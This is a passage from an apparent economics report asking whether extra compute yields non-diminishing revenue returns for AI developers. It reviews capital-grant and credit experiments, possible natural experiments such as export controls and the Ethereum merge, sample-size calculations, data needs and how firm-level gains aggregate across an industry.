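where Y is their output in money, C is the compute they buy in the form of AI services, and B covers everything else. They keep buying until the last unit only just pays for itself, so the price of a unit settles at aBC^(a−1). Their total spending is then aBC^a, or a times their output. This spending is the combined revenue of the firms selling the service, and its elasticity with respect to compute is a, the same as for the customers' output.

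If AI services were like the computers of 1988 to 1992, with a = 0.034, doubling the compute behind them would raise the sellers' combined revenue by only 2.4 per cent, because the price of a unit would fall by almost half. One developer could still increase its revenue by much more by taking customers from another. A shortage of compute could delay the fall in price.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that customers never find new uses for what they buy. Brynjolfsson and Hitt report that spending on computers rose steadily while the price of computing power fell by nearly 20 per cent a year. Firms kept adopting computers and changing their work to use them, which raises B and perhaps a. AI that could do whole jobs might increase a by much more. But without new uses or better models, the sellers' revenue would grow as fast as compute only if a were 1, meaning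 that customers' output doubled whenever the compute did.

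## What experiments with capital show about firm growth

The studies of cloud services and AI specialists followed firms that chose what to buy, so the researchers had to use outside events such as lightning to separate the effects of a purchase from the firm's reasons for making it. The evidence on capital is better. Researchers have given capital to some firms and not others by lottery, and governments have changed who could borrow or how much tax firms saved by buying a new machine. Since compute is a form of capital, these cases show what usually happens when a firm gets more of an input it can accumulate, for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

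More capital does not always make a firm grow. A firm that can borrow as much as it likes at the market rate already owns every machine that earns more than the interest on it. McKenzie (2017) points out in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* that giving money to such a firm only makes its owner richer. A credit-constrained firm, the financial counterpart of a compute-constrained one, can't borrow all it wants at that rate, so it still has profitable purchases to make.

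### Grants by lottery

*Returns to Capital in Microenterprises* (De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff, 2008) studied 408 tiny businesses in Sri Lanka, such as grocery shops, lace makers and bicycle repairers. None had paid employees, and the median business had about $180 of capital apart from land and buildings. The researchers gave about $100 or $200, in cash or equipment, to owners chosen by lottery, and then surveyed all the owners every quarter until 2007.

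The extra capital earned 4.6 to 5.3 per cent a month after inflation, or about 60 per cent a year, while banks and microfinance lenders charged 12 to 20 per cent a year. These returns are averages over very different businesses, and those owned by women showed no positive return.

The smaller grant, 10,000 rupees, raised monthly profit by 760 rupees, and the larger one, 20,000 rupees, raised it by 900. These estimates suggest steeply diminishing returns, since the second 10,000 rupees added only 140 rupees a month, but they are too imprecise to rule out that it earned as much as the first (p = 0.39). The elasticity of profit with respect to capital, 0.38, doesn't settle the matter either, because profit here includes what the owner's own work earns. An elasticity below 1 is therefore compatible with constant returns, as it was for the company with advertising income.

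Evidence from Mexico cited by de Mel and colleagues points more clearly to diminishing returns. Businesses there with less than $200 of capital earned about 15 per cent a month on it, while those with more than $500 earned 40 to 60 per cent a year. But this compares different businesses, whose owners may have differed in ability.

In Sri Lanka, a grant of 10,000 rupees added 547 rupees to monthly profit in the first year and 488 in the second, a difference well within the margin of error. Profits rose to a higher level and stayed there. The title of a later paper by the same researchers, listed in J-PAL's *Offering Cash and In-Kind Transfers to Grow and Sustain Microenterprises*, describes the effects of these one-time transfers as long-lasting.

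McKenzie's Nigerian study tested much larger grants. In 2011 the government launched a business plan competition for people aged 40 or younger, and almost 24,000 applied. The best plans won outright, and McKenzie drew another 729 winners at random from 1,841 semi-finalists. Winners received about $50,000 on average in four instalments, and had to meet modest sales and hiring targets to get the last two. The table gives the average number of workers, including the owner. Applicants without a business count as zero.

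| Years after applying | New firms, not drawn | New firms, winners | Existing firms, not drawn | Existing firms, winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 8.1 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 8.2 |

Winners grew quickly while the instalments were arriving, but their average size stopped rising after the second year. Their purchases of capital also slowed. Winners with new firms bought about $10,000 more equipment and property than the comparison group in the second year, but only about $1,000 more in the third, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Part of the large effect on new firms came from businesses that would not otherwise have existed. After three years, winners who had planned a new firm were 37 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to be running one.

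By the fifth year the winners had lost some of their lead. Nigeria was in its worst recession for 30 years, and McKenzie suggests the weak economy may have held back the larger firms. But the comparison firms went through the same recession and barely shrank. The grants may instead have pushed some winners above the size they could sustain, but one survey taken during a recession isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

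McKenzie estimates that the extra capital in Nigeria earned between 0.4 and 3.4 per cent a month, depending on the year, the type of firm and the formula. These returns are lower than those in Sri Lanka, where the grants were at least 250 times smaller. Diminishing returns could explain the difference, but so could differences between the countries and the kinds of business. Within Nigeria, winners who received larger grants grew larger, but the amounts were not random, because consultants had assessed how much each business plan needed.

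### Changes in credit and tax rules

Indian banks must lend at least 40 per cent of their net credit to a "priority sector" that includes small industrial firms. In 1998 the government raised the size limit for these firms from 6.5 million to 30 million rupees of plant and machinery, and in 2000 it lowered it to 10 million. *Do Firms Want to Borrow More?* (Banerjee and Duflo, 2014) uses the loan files of 249 clients of one state-owned bank to compare firms that gained and lost eligibility with smaller firms that had been eligible throughout.

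For the largest of the newly eligible firms, credit limits grew by an average of 9 per cent a year before the first change, 15 per cent after it, and zero after the second. Growth in sales and profits rose and fell with growth in the limits. A 1 per cent increase in bank credit raised sales by about 0.75 per cent, and each extra rupee of credit raised profit before interest by 1.05 rupees. The bank charged about 16 per cent interest and informal lenders charged 30 to 60 per cent, so these firms could profitably have used much more credit than they had.

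The elasticity of 0.75 understates the return, because bank credit was only about half of the firms' short-term funding. If their other funding stayed the same, a one per cent increase in bank credit raised working capital (the money a firm uses to pay wages and buy materials) by about half a per cent. The elasticity with respect to working capital would then be about 1.5. Banerjee and Duflo also find increasing returns to working capital, using a particular form of production function.

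Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing non-diminishing returns, but it doesn't suggest that the firms could have grown without limit. Working capital pays for several inputs at once, so the result partly reflects returns to scale. Banerjee and Duflo also assume that a firm can expand output only so far once it has built its factory. They interpret the increasing returns as a sign of credit constraints, since a firm that could borrow freely would already have expanded until returns began to diminish. Similarly, an AI developer with a compute elasticity above 1 may simply be very short of compute.

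The slowdown after 2000 supports the view that credit caused the earlier growth, since a general boom among larger firms would not have ended just when they lost eligibility. It doesn't show how long that growth would have lasted, because the bank had stopped increasing these firms' credit.

A simple comparison of loans and profits that ignored the rule changes would have made the effect of credit look much smaller, probably because loan officers were lending more to failing clients to keep them from defaulting. In Sri Lanka, too, estimates of returns from the lottery were more than twice as high as those from ordinary statistical comparisons, probably because owners reported their capital inaccurately. The correlation between a firm's compute and its revenue could therefore understate the causal effect as well as overstate it.

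In the United States, a tax rule called bonus depreciation lets firms deduct more of the price of new equipment from their taxable income immediately instead of over several years. In *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, Zwick and Mahon (2017) examined more than 120,000 firms and found that the rule raised investment in eligible equipment, relative to other capital, by 10.4 per cent between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9 per cent between 2008 and 2010. Small firms responded almost twice as strongly as big ones.

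Firms responded strongly when the tax saving was immediate but not when it would come later. According to Tax Foundation's *Expensing Leads to More Investment and Higher Employment*, firms with accumulated losses did not take advantage of the rule, even though they could have used the deductions once they were profitable again. This suggests that some firms were short of cash, but Zwick and Mahon say that fixed costs of investing could also amplify the response.

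In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021) studied American factories after tax rules made capital cheaper. Investment and employment rose, but wages and productivity did not. In the February 2022 version of the paper, they also report an increase in the factories' total production. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the study covers 1997 to 2011, and employment grew in line with investment. The factories seem to have expanded by adding people along with equipment, which is compatible with diminishing returns to equipment alone.

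The American studies don't estimate what an extra machine earned, so they can't show whether returns fell as firms invested more. They do give some evidence on how long the effects lasted. Tax Foundation quotes a county-level study by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, which found a "large and sustained effect on the level of local employment". This means that employment stayed higher than it would otherwise have been, not that it kept growing faster.

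### A higher level or faster growth

If a firm's sales are charted over time on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, steady growth appears as a straight line and faster growth as a steeper one. Lifting a constraint usually makes the line steeper for a few years, after which it runs parallel to its old path at a higher level. If returns did not diminish and the firm kept reinvesting, the line would stay steeper.

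The table compares two invented firms that had each been growing by 3 per cent a year and now have sales of 100. The first is moving to a higher level of sales and closes about a fifth of the remaining gap each year. The second now grows permanently by 15 per cent a year.

| Year | Sales, rise in level | Sales, lasting rise in growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 115 | 115 |
| 2 | 129 | 132 |
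| 3 | 143 | 152 |
| 5 | 168 | 201 |
| 10 | 220 | 405 |
| 20 | 311 | 1,637 |

After two years the two firms differ by about 2 per cent, far less than the usual noise in business data. In the second year of the Sri Lankan study, the standard error of the gain in profit was more than half as large as the gain. A two-year study would show that both firms had grown much faster than before, but a researcher would have no good way to tell which one was about to slow down.

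The size of the rise in level depends on how quickly returns diminish. Take a business whose last unit of capital earns 60 per cent a year, roughly the Sri Lankan return, and suppose it can now borrow at 20 per cent. It will keep borrowing until its return has fallen to a third of what it was. If its profit is proportional to K^a, where K is its capital, it will need

3^(1/(1−a))

times as much capital. With a at 0.38, the Sri Lankan estimate, capital grows about sixfold, profit doubles, and then this source of growth is exhausted. With a at 0.8, capital grows 243-fold and profit 81-fold. Only if a is 1 or more does the firm have no stopping point.

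The middle case makes early signs of explosive growth hard to recognise. At 15 per cent a year, profit would take more than 30 years to grow 81-fold. A firm with mildly diminishing returns could therefore grow quickly for decades because it started far below the size it could profitably reach. Following firms for longer improves the test, but the return on each added unit of capital is more informative than the number of years of growth.

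The design of the grant experiments also favours a one-off rise over continued growth, because each winner received a single award. Even a firm with constant returns would stop growing if its owner spent the extra profit at home. In Sri Lanka, an owner who earned 5 per cent a month on the grant and reinvested all of it would have increased the gain by about 80 per cent within a year, from 547 rupees to roughly 980. The estimate for the second year was 488. Either the owners spent most of the extra profit or reinvesting it earned them much less, and the profit figures alone aren't enough to tell which. The grants do show that a high return on added capital doesn't by itself start compound growth.

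### How far the comparison with compute goes

Based on these experiments, it is reasonable to expect by default that compute will help a firm grow rapidly while it is catching up, then at a rate closer to normal. But most of the firms were very different from an AI developer, because the grants went to small businesses in countries where credit was scarce. A return of 105 per cent when bank loans were available at 16 per cent reflects a badly working credit market at least as much as the productivity of machines. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round, so its constraint was how soon it could get chips at an acceptable price. The American tax studies cover conditions closer to an AI developer's, and in those studies the big firms responded least.

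Compute also improves faster than the equipment in these experiments. A sewing machine bought in 2007 does much the same work as one bought in 2005, whereas a dollar spent on compute buys more operations each year and can run better models. If that continues, the level an AI developer is moving towards keeps rising, and its growth after the initial burst could settle well above that of a shop or factory, though the capital experiments can't show by how much. They also don't test anything like training a model once and running many copies of it, which is the main reason to think that compute might be an exception.

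Finally, the capital increases in these studies were all smaller than the growth in OpenAI's compute, which makes the parallel less close. Three years after applying, winners with new firms in Nigeria had about 4.5 times as much capital as the comparison group, and most of the other increases were smaller. OpenAI's compute, measured in operations, grew about 17-fold in two years.

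## How a decisive test could be designed, and the data it needs

The main obstacle to measuring what compute does for firms is that they buy it when they expect to grow. Because they order it ahead of the growth they forecast, looking only at compute that arrived before the growth doesn't help much. Causation can also run in reverse, with revenue coming first and paying for the chips.

Suppose 1 per cent more compute raises a firm's revenue by 0.7 per cent (an elasticity of 0.7), and firms buy 2 per cent more compute for every 1 per cent they expect rising demand to add to their revenue. If their forecasts are right and nothing else affects their purchases, revenue rises by 1.2 per cent for every 1 per cent more compute, which looks like increasing returns. If half of the variation in compute growth comes from these forecasts and half from causes unrelated to demand, the measured elasticity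 is 0.95. Estimating the true elasticity requires using only the variation in compute growth that is unrelated to demand.

### The regression

A regression estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. The following one lets the effect of compute change with the size of the firm:

g_R(i,t) = a_i + d_t + β g_C(i,t−1) + γ g_C(i,t−1) s(i,t−1) + h X(i,t) + u(i,t)

- g_R(i,t) is the growth of firm i's revenue in period t, measured as a change in its logarithm.
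- g_C(i,t−1) is the growth of the firm's compute in the period before, measured the same way and in operations.
- s(i,t−1) is the firm's size: the logarithm of its compute, halfway through that growth, minus the average for all firms.
- a_i is the firm's own usual growth rate, and d_t is whatever affects all firms in a period, such as a published improvement in algorithms.
- X(i,t) is the growth of other inputs, such as staff, and h is their effect.
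- u(i,t) is everything else.

The coefficient β is the elasticity for a firm of average size. The coefficient γ is the change in elasticity for each unit of s, which corresponds to about 2.7 times as much compute. A firm of size s therefore has an elasticity of e = β + γs, and the revenue from one more unit of compute does not fall as long as

e − 1 + γ/e ≥ 0

If γ is zero, returns diminish when β is below 1. Otherwise, whether they diminish depends on both coefficients. With β at 1 and γ at −0.05, an average firm already has diminishing returns, and a tenfold increase in compute lowers its elasticity by about 0.12. The company with $10 billion of advertising income and $2 billion from each unit of compute has an elasticity of only 0.5 at five units, but γ is 0.25 there, so the expression equals zero and returns are constant.

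The lag in the equation allows for the time between buying a chip and earning from it. Epoch AI notes that the cloud company CoreWeave reported a gap of about three months between chip delivery and revenue in May 2025, and "within weeks" by the end of that year. Chips that train models or run experiments take longer to pay off, so a full regression would include several lags, add up their coefficients and compare the sum with 1.

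None of this removes the effect of forecasts. For that, researchers need an instrument, an outside event that does for compute what lightning did in the French study of cloud services. In the simplest case,

e = (difference in revenue growth between affected and unaffected firms) / (difference in their compute growth)

with both growth rates in logarithms. If a lottery leaves the winners with twice as much compute as the losers and 62 per cent more revenue, e is ln 1.62 / ln 2, or 0.70. Estimating γ as well takes an event that hit both small and large firms, and a measure of each firm's size from before the event.

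### Public computing programmes

Governments lend out large computers, and far more people apply than the machines can serve. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the American pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Many applicants have little compute of their own. The paper cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing.

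Reviewers choose the winners, so winning projects probably had better prospects even without the award. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a monthly review and awards that last a year. When a good project requests a machine that is full, the pilot moves it to another where possible. The published rules contain no mention of a lottery.

Researchers can still learn something from a merit ranking by comparing applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should be nearly alike. This method, called regression discontinuity, requires scores for both successful and rejected applicants, and many applicants near the cut-off. Australia's national scheme received 245 applications, which asked for nearly three times the available hours, according to Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*. If a tenth of them scored close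 to the cut-off, researchers would have about 25 projects a year to compare.

The records are also hard to get. For *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed the operators of Britain's public research computers and asked them for job logs and, where possible, the reasons for rejections. Because of privacy rules, paperwork and the effort involved, no operator could release a dataset on workable terms before the project ended.

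Most of these programmes serve researchers, who produce papers rather than revenue. The European Union's AI Factories and India's subsidised GPUs suit the test better because they also serve start-ups. Simply comparing the start-ups that win compute with those that are rejected would still be misleading, for two reasons. A rejected start-up can rent GPUs from a commercial cloud, which narrows the difference in compute between the two groups. A winner that would have bought the same hours anyway can spend the money it saves on engineers or advertising, so the award changes more than its compute.

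Allocating places by lottery among start-ups that reviewers rate equally would remove selection bias. An oversubscribed programme has to refuse some applicants anyway, so a lottery is easier to defend than experiments with scheduling on a live national system, which no operator could ethically run, according to Zachariadis and colleagues. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a NAIRR operations centre. The centre is now working out how the permanent programme will run, so the United States has an opportunity to introduce a lottery.

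China has built public computing centres in stages since 2009, when the first national supercomputing centre opened in Tianjin. *The Impact of Computing Infrastructure Construction on Innovation in Manufacturing Enterprises* (2025) uses their openings as a natural experiment on listed manufacturers between 2003 and 2023. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares changes at affected firms with changes at unaffected firms over the same years. Innovation increased after the openings, and more so at firms that spent more on research or had a larger share of their market. But governments may put supercomputers in places that are about to prosper, which could also explain the increase. The study also measures innovation instead of revenue, and records when a centre opened instead of how many hours each firm used, so it gives no compute elasticity.

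### Late data centres and full power grids

The most direct natural experiment for firms the size of OpenAI would be an accidental delay to a data centre, such as one that opens six months late because of a faulty electrical transformer. Researchers would estimate what a known amount of compute is worth to the developer by comparing its revenue growth with that of developers whose sites opened on time. They would need the opening date in the original contract.

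However, a developer short of capacity may pay more for substitute compute, as Anthropic's short-term purchases show, so a delay could raise its costs without reducing its revenue much. A cloud provider with one late site can also give its remaining chips to its most valuable customers, so the firms that lose out will be those with weaker prospects.

A related event occurs when a grid operator stops connecting new data centres in one area, as Ireland's did around Dublin. Such a pause restricts a place more than a firm, because a firm can serve Irish customers from data centres abroad. Researchers could learn more from local businesses that must keep their data nearby. Operators also tend to pause connections where data centres have been growing fastest, so the affected areas are unusual to begin with.

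### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China for security reasons, so the controls could provide outside variation in Chinese firms' access to compute. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) explains that the October 2023 rules cover any AI chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. This threshold applies to chips rather than firms, so every Chinese developer faces the same limit, and chipmakers can design products that fall just under it. To compare firms, researchers would need to know which ones depended on the restricted chips before the rules came out.

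The Entity List, by contrast, names individual firms, and suppliers need a licence to send them almost anything of American origin. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) studied listed firms using 2012 to 2024 data from Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts. Officials added firms to the list at different times, so the study could compare firms already on it with others. Listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent.

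The 58 per cent reflects the loss of several inputs, not just compute, because the restrictions cover software and machinery as well as chips, and staff and assets shrank too. Officials also choose firms in strategic industries, and Albertson and colleagues could not systematically check whether a listed firm moved business to a new company outside the list. The study is still a useful model because it finds a large causal effect on revenue using accounts that other researchers can buy. With data on each firm's chips, the same method could come much closer to estimating a compute elasticity.

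The export controls may also affect some uses of compute more than others. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* finds that the controls have not prevented Chinese developers from producing highly competitive models, but may make it harder to run them for large numbers of customers. If so, a study of Chinese developers' revenue would mostly measure the return to compute used to serve customers.

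Export controls become a weaker experiment every year as Chinese firms switch to domestic chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that domestic suppliers' share of China's AI chip market will rise to 50 per cent in 2026. It also reports that the Trump administration has approved exports of Nvidia's second-most powerful AI chip. That reversal could help researchers, as India's reversal of its lending rules did, if firms that had been short of chips grew faster once they could buy them again.

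### Cryptocurrency mining

Ethereum miners used to earn the cryptocurrency Ether by running GPUs day and night on a computing puzzle. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that these miners bought at least 10 per cent of all GPUs produced between October 2020 and March 2022. The Ethereum network stopped using the puzzle on 15 September 2022, so the miners' GPUs lost their main use that day for a reason unrelated to AI.

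Ethereum's switch away from mining is a flawed natural experiment. People had known about the switch for years, and resale prices of GPUs fell before it happened. Much of the hardware also stayed in mining. Kiffer and colleagues estimate that at least 41 per cent of Ethereum's mining power moved to other cryptocurrencies at the peak, and that 12 per cent was still there more than five months later, although mining earned almost 90 per cent less. However, two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, switched their GPUs to AI and other heavy computing.

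The freed chips were not ideal for AI either. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) describes a special line that Nvidia sold to some miners, which had no display outputs and a lower peak voltage and frequency. It also notes that Nvidia obscured how much of its revenue came from mining, so the number of chips is uncertain. OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven weeks after the switch, and any AI firm that grew in 2023 may have grown because of the demand that followed.

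A newer cryptocurrency has produced the opposite shock. According to *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), mining a coin called Pearl raised the use of cheap GPUs on the rental site vast.ai from about 57 to 94 per cent of capacity. Their median price rose by about 38 per cent, while the price of data-centre GPUs, which miners used less, rose by about 15 per cent. The paper attributes the 23-percentage-point difference to Pearl. This assumes that both prices would have risen at the same rate without the coin. Prices were stable for the six months beforehand, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

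Firms that rented cheap GPUs therefore faced higher prices for a reason unrelated to their own prospects. If they used less compute as a result, researchers could compare their revenue with that of firms using other chips. However, the comparison would only cover small users, because large AI developers don't use these GPUs. Long contracts also protect many firms from current prices. The Information reported that start-ups signed three- and four-year deals during the GPU shortage of 2022.

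### When compute suddenly became more useful

An event can also change the value of compute that organisations already have. In 2012 a system trained on GPUs won ImageNet, an annual image recognition contest, and showed that these chips made deep learning (training large neural networks) work much better than most researchers expected. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) used this surprise to study who benefits when a field starts to need a lot of compute. Their data cover 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences.

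One study used conferences outside AI, which deep learning had barely affected, to estimate how many papers each kind of organisation would have published at AI conferences without the rise of deep learning. The method, generalized synthetic control, gives most weight to the outside conferences that closely matched the AI conferences before 2012. The largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than estimated, and the top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

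This is good evidence that a group of well-resourced organisations pulled ahead, but weaker evidence that compute was the reason. Ahmed and Wahed did not measure how much compute each organisation had, and inferred its importance partly from the topics of the papers. Deep learning also raised the value of large private datasets and scarce specialists, and big technology firms had more of both. Nor does publishing more papers show that a firm's sales grew.

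Later studies of publications record the hardware but lack an outside event that changed access to it. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) finds no consistent link between the number of GPUs and the number of papers, but a clearer positive one when it measures compute in operations per second. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found 5,360 papers on language processing that gave both the model and number of their GPUs, and those with more hardware were not reliably more influential. Both results are correlations, and they may reflect other ways in which better-funded laboratories differ.

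### How many firms a test needs

Even a perfect lottery would settle nothing with too few firms. Suppose that researchers double the compute of half the firms in a sample and want to tell an elasticity of 1.0 from one of 0.8. The compute should raise revenue by 100 per cent in the first case and by 74 per cent in the second. The number of firms in each group is

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / (Δe · ln k)²

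Here σ is the standard deviation of growth in log revenue, Δe is the difference between the two elasticities, and k is the factor by which compute grows. The values 1.96 and 0.84, from the normal distribution, give the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 per cent risk of finding one when none exists.

If σ is 0.5, a firm one standard deviation above average ends up with about 65 per cent more revenue than an average firm that started with the same revenue. In that case, n is 3.92 / (0.2 × 0.693)², or about 204 firms per group. The table gives the result for other cases.

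| Change in compute | Elasticities to tell apart | Firms per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less | 1.0 and 0.8 | 1,970 |
| 2 times | 1.0 and 0.8 | 204 |
| 2 times | 1.0 and 0.9 | 817 |
| 10 times | 1.0 and 0.8 | 19 |
| 10 times | 1.0 and 0.9 | 74 |

A large change in compute improves a study's precision far more than a large sample does. If Pearl made firms cut their compute by a fifth, a study would need almost 2,000 firms in each group to estimate the effect of compute as precisely as it could with 19 firms in each group and a tenfold increase. For the same reason, a study needs more firms when it can't fully control who gets compute. If the losers of a lottery rent enough GPUs elsewhere to halve the difference in log compute between the groups, the study needs four times as many firms.

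These figures apply to a single average elasticity. To find out whether elasticity falls with firm size, researchers have to estimate it separately for small and large firms. Each estimate uses only half the sample, and the difference between them includes the errors of both, so detecting a drop of 0.2 from small to large firms takes four times as many firms, or about 817 per group when compute doubles.

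There are fewer than ten frontier AI developers. With four in each group and a doubling of compute, by the same formula, a test could only distinguish elasticities that differ by about 1.4, such as 1.0 and −0.4. Following the same eight firms for more quarters would help a little, but a firm's results are similar from quarter to quarter, so extra quarters add less information than extra firms would. Albertson and colleagues use a permutation test for small groups, which reassigns the label "affected" among the firms in many ways and checks how often a difference as large as the observed one arises by chance. This avoids some unreliable assumptions but doesn't add information. Eight firms also differ in so many ways that one successful product could decide the result.

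A frontier developer could learn more by running its own experiment. It has millions of customers, so it could randomly give some regions or groups of business users more serving capacity for a few months, with higher usage limits and shorter waits, and record what they spend. This would precisely estimate the return to serving compute at the developer's present size. It would not measure the return to training or research, because every customer gets the improved model, which leaves no comparison group.

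For compute as a whole, the best design is probably a lottery among several hundred AI start-ups. Some winners should receive twice their present compute and others ten times as much, so that researchers can compare the revenue from the first added units with that from later ones. The De Mel experiment in Sri Lanka used two sizes of grant to make this comparison. The organisers could also give some firms money for staff, some compute, and some both. A firm may hire people because it won compute, so subtracting the effect of the new staff would give a biased answer. Awarding money for staff at random would show how much the return to compute depends on having people to use it.

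Because start-ups are small, such a lottery would test only small amounts of compute. A constant return between 10 and 1,000 GPUs would not prove that the return stays constant at a million.

### The data

The table lists the data a test would need. Some of it is public as of late 2026, but companies and tax authorities hold the most useful records.

| Data | Who holds it | What is public | What is missing |
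|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by type | Developers, cloud providers, chipmakers | Outside estimates for large owners; OpenAI's gigawatts | Chips that each firm rents, month by month |
| Utilization | Data-centre operators | Job logs from some American research computers | Useful work done, as opposed to time reserved |
| Prices paid | Cloud providers and their customers | Rental prices on open markets; some large commitments | Price, length and starting date of each contract |
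| Serving, training or research | Developers | Anthropic's filing; an estimate for OpenAI in 2024 | The same split for other developers |
| Staff | Developers, tax authorities | Headcounts in filings; online résumés | A separate count of researchers |
| Value added | Tax and statistical agencies | Accounts of listed firms | Purchases from suppliers by private firms |
| Output prices | Developers | List prices | Discounts, and prices adjusted for quality |
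| Rivals' sales | Rivals, cloud marketplaces, tax authorities | Accounts of listed rivals | Sales by product and customer |
| Failed firms | Business registers, courts, cloud providers | Dates of closure | How much compute they had |

The data on who owns AI chips are better than the data on who uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) provides a public dataset of large AI systems and their owners. The dataset added fewer Chinese systems in 2021 and 2022, probably because their owners had become more secretive, but it added more again in 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, so a list of owners leaves out much of what a revenue study needs. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 draws partly on an internal memo from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

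A study must also match each firm's revenue with all the compute that produced it. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, OpenAI receives part of the revenue, but OpenAI's published capacity presumably excludes the chips Microsoft uses. Epoch AI estimates that including them might raise OpenAI's compute by around 25 per cent, and by 50 per cent at most. If that share changes from year to year, the measured elasticity will change too.

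Firms may also not be using all the chips they have bought. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Installed chips may also sit idle. Zachariadis and colleagues found that British research computers record how long a user reserves a machine, not how much useful work it does, and that charging by reservation encourages users to ask for more time than they need. If firms leave a larger share of their chips idle as they grow, the return to compute will seem to diminish even if each working chip earns as much as before.

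The quickest improvement would be to join existing records. Cloud providers' records, like those that Brand and colleagues used, show how much computing each customer rents but not what it sells. Tax authorities have records of those firms' sales, wages and purchases. A statistical agency could match the two sets of records in a secure facility, much as the French studies joined surveys to company accounts. The combined data would cover thousands of firms over many years, including those that bought compute and failed.

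Matched records would make the natural experiments far more useful, though they would not remove reverse causation. For example, researchers could see which firms rented from a data centre that opened late, whether those firms found other chips, and what happened to their sales.

### Results to agree on beforehand

Researchers who see the data before they choose the lag, the measure of compute or the group of firms can pick whichever gives the answer they prefer. OpenAI's returns looked constant when compute was measured in gigawatts but diminishing when it was measured in operations, so the choice of measure alone could determine the result. Researchers should publish their plan before the first award. They should measure compute in operations, and revenue at constant prices for service of the same quality.

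The test also needs a rule for handling failed firms. Their revenue is zero, which has no logarithm, so a regression in logarithms drops them without warning. One solution is to average revenue over all the firms in each group, counting closed firms as zero, and then take the logarithm of each average.

No sample can show that an elasticity is exactly 1, so the plan needs a margin. A reasonable choice is 0.9, at which the revenue from an extra unit falls by about a fifth when compute grows tenfold. The possible results would then count as follows:

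- For non-diminishing returns: the 95 per cent confidence interval for the elasticity lies above 0.9 among both the smaller and the larger firms, and the interval for the difference between them rules out a drop of more than 0.1.
- Against: the whole interval for the larger firms lies below 0.9.
- Undecided: anything else, including a high elasticity among firms that still have customers waiting for capacity.

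With a tenfold increase in compute and σ at 0.5, this takes about 300 firms per group, because comparing small and large firms requires four times the 74 in the table. The results should be checked after three years and again after five, because for the first two years a firm moving to a higher level of sales can look just like one with permanently faster growth. A result in favour of undiminished returns should also hold in at least one natural experiment among much larger firms, such as one based on data centre delays, before anyone applies it to OpenAI or Anthropic.

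## Whether growth in some firms adds up to growth in the economy

A lottery for compute would show how much the winners grow, but not whether some of that growth comes at the losers' expense. One small firm can expand without changing the prices it pays or charges, but if all firms expanded at once, they would be hiring from one another and selling to the same customers.

Suppose ten firms each have 100 units of compute and 100 engineers. They can buy more compute, but they already employ all 1,000 engineers with the right skills. A firm's output is proportional to the square root of the product of its compute and its number of engineers, so a firm that doubles both also doubles its output.

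| | Total compute | Total engineers | Output of the first firm | Output of the other nine | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| First firm doubles compute and staff | 1,100 | 1,000 | 2.00 | 8.49 | 10.49 |
| All ten double compute | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1.41 | 12.73 | 14.14 |

In the second row, the first firm doubles its compute and sells twice as much, so its elasticity is 1. But about half of its gain is output that the other nine firms lost when their engineers left. The industry as a whole has 10 per cent more compute and only 4.9 per cent more output, so its elasticity is about 0.5. The industry's elasticity is also about 0.5 when all ten firms double their compute.

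Falling prices widen the gap. If customers buy 2 per cent more for every 1 per cent cut in price, the ten firms must cut their prices by about 16 per cent to sell 41 per cent more output, so their combined revenue rises by 19 per cent.

A similar gap appears in standard models of how firms grow. *The Value of Organizational Learning Technologies* (Beraja and Talamàs, 2026) uses one in which each firm has decreasing returns to labour, with an exponent of 0.75. By its formula, a single firm that becomes 10 per cent more productive expands by 46 per cent, because it can hire as many people as it wants at the going wage. If every firm becomes 10 per cent more productive, total output rises by only 10 per cent, because all firms share a fixed supply of workers.

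### Sales taken from competitors

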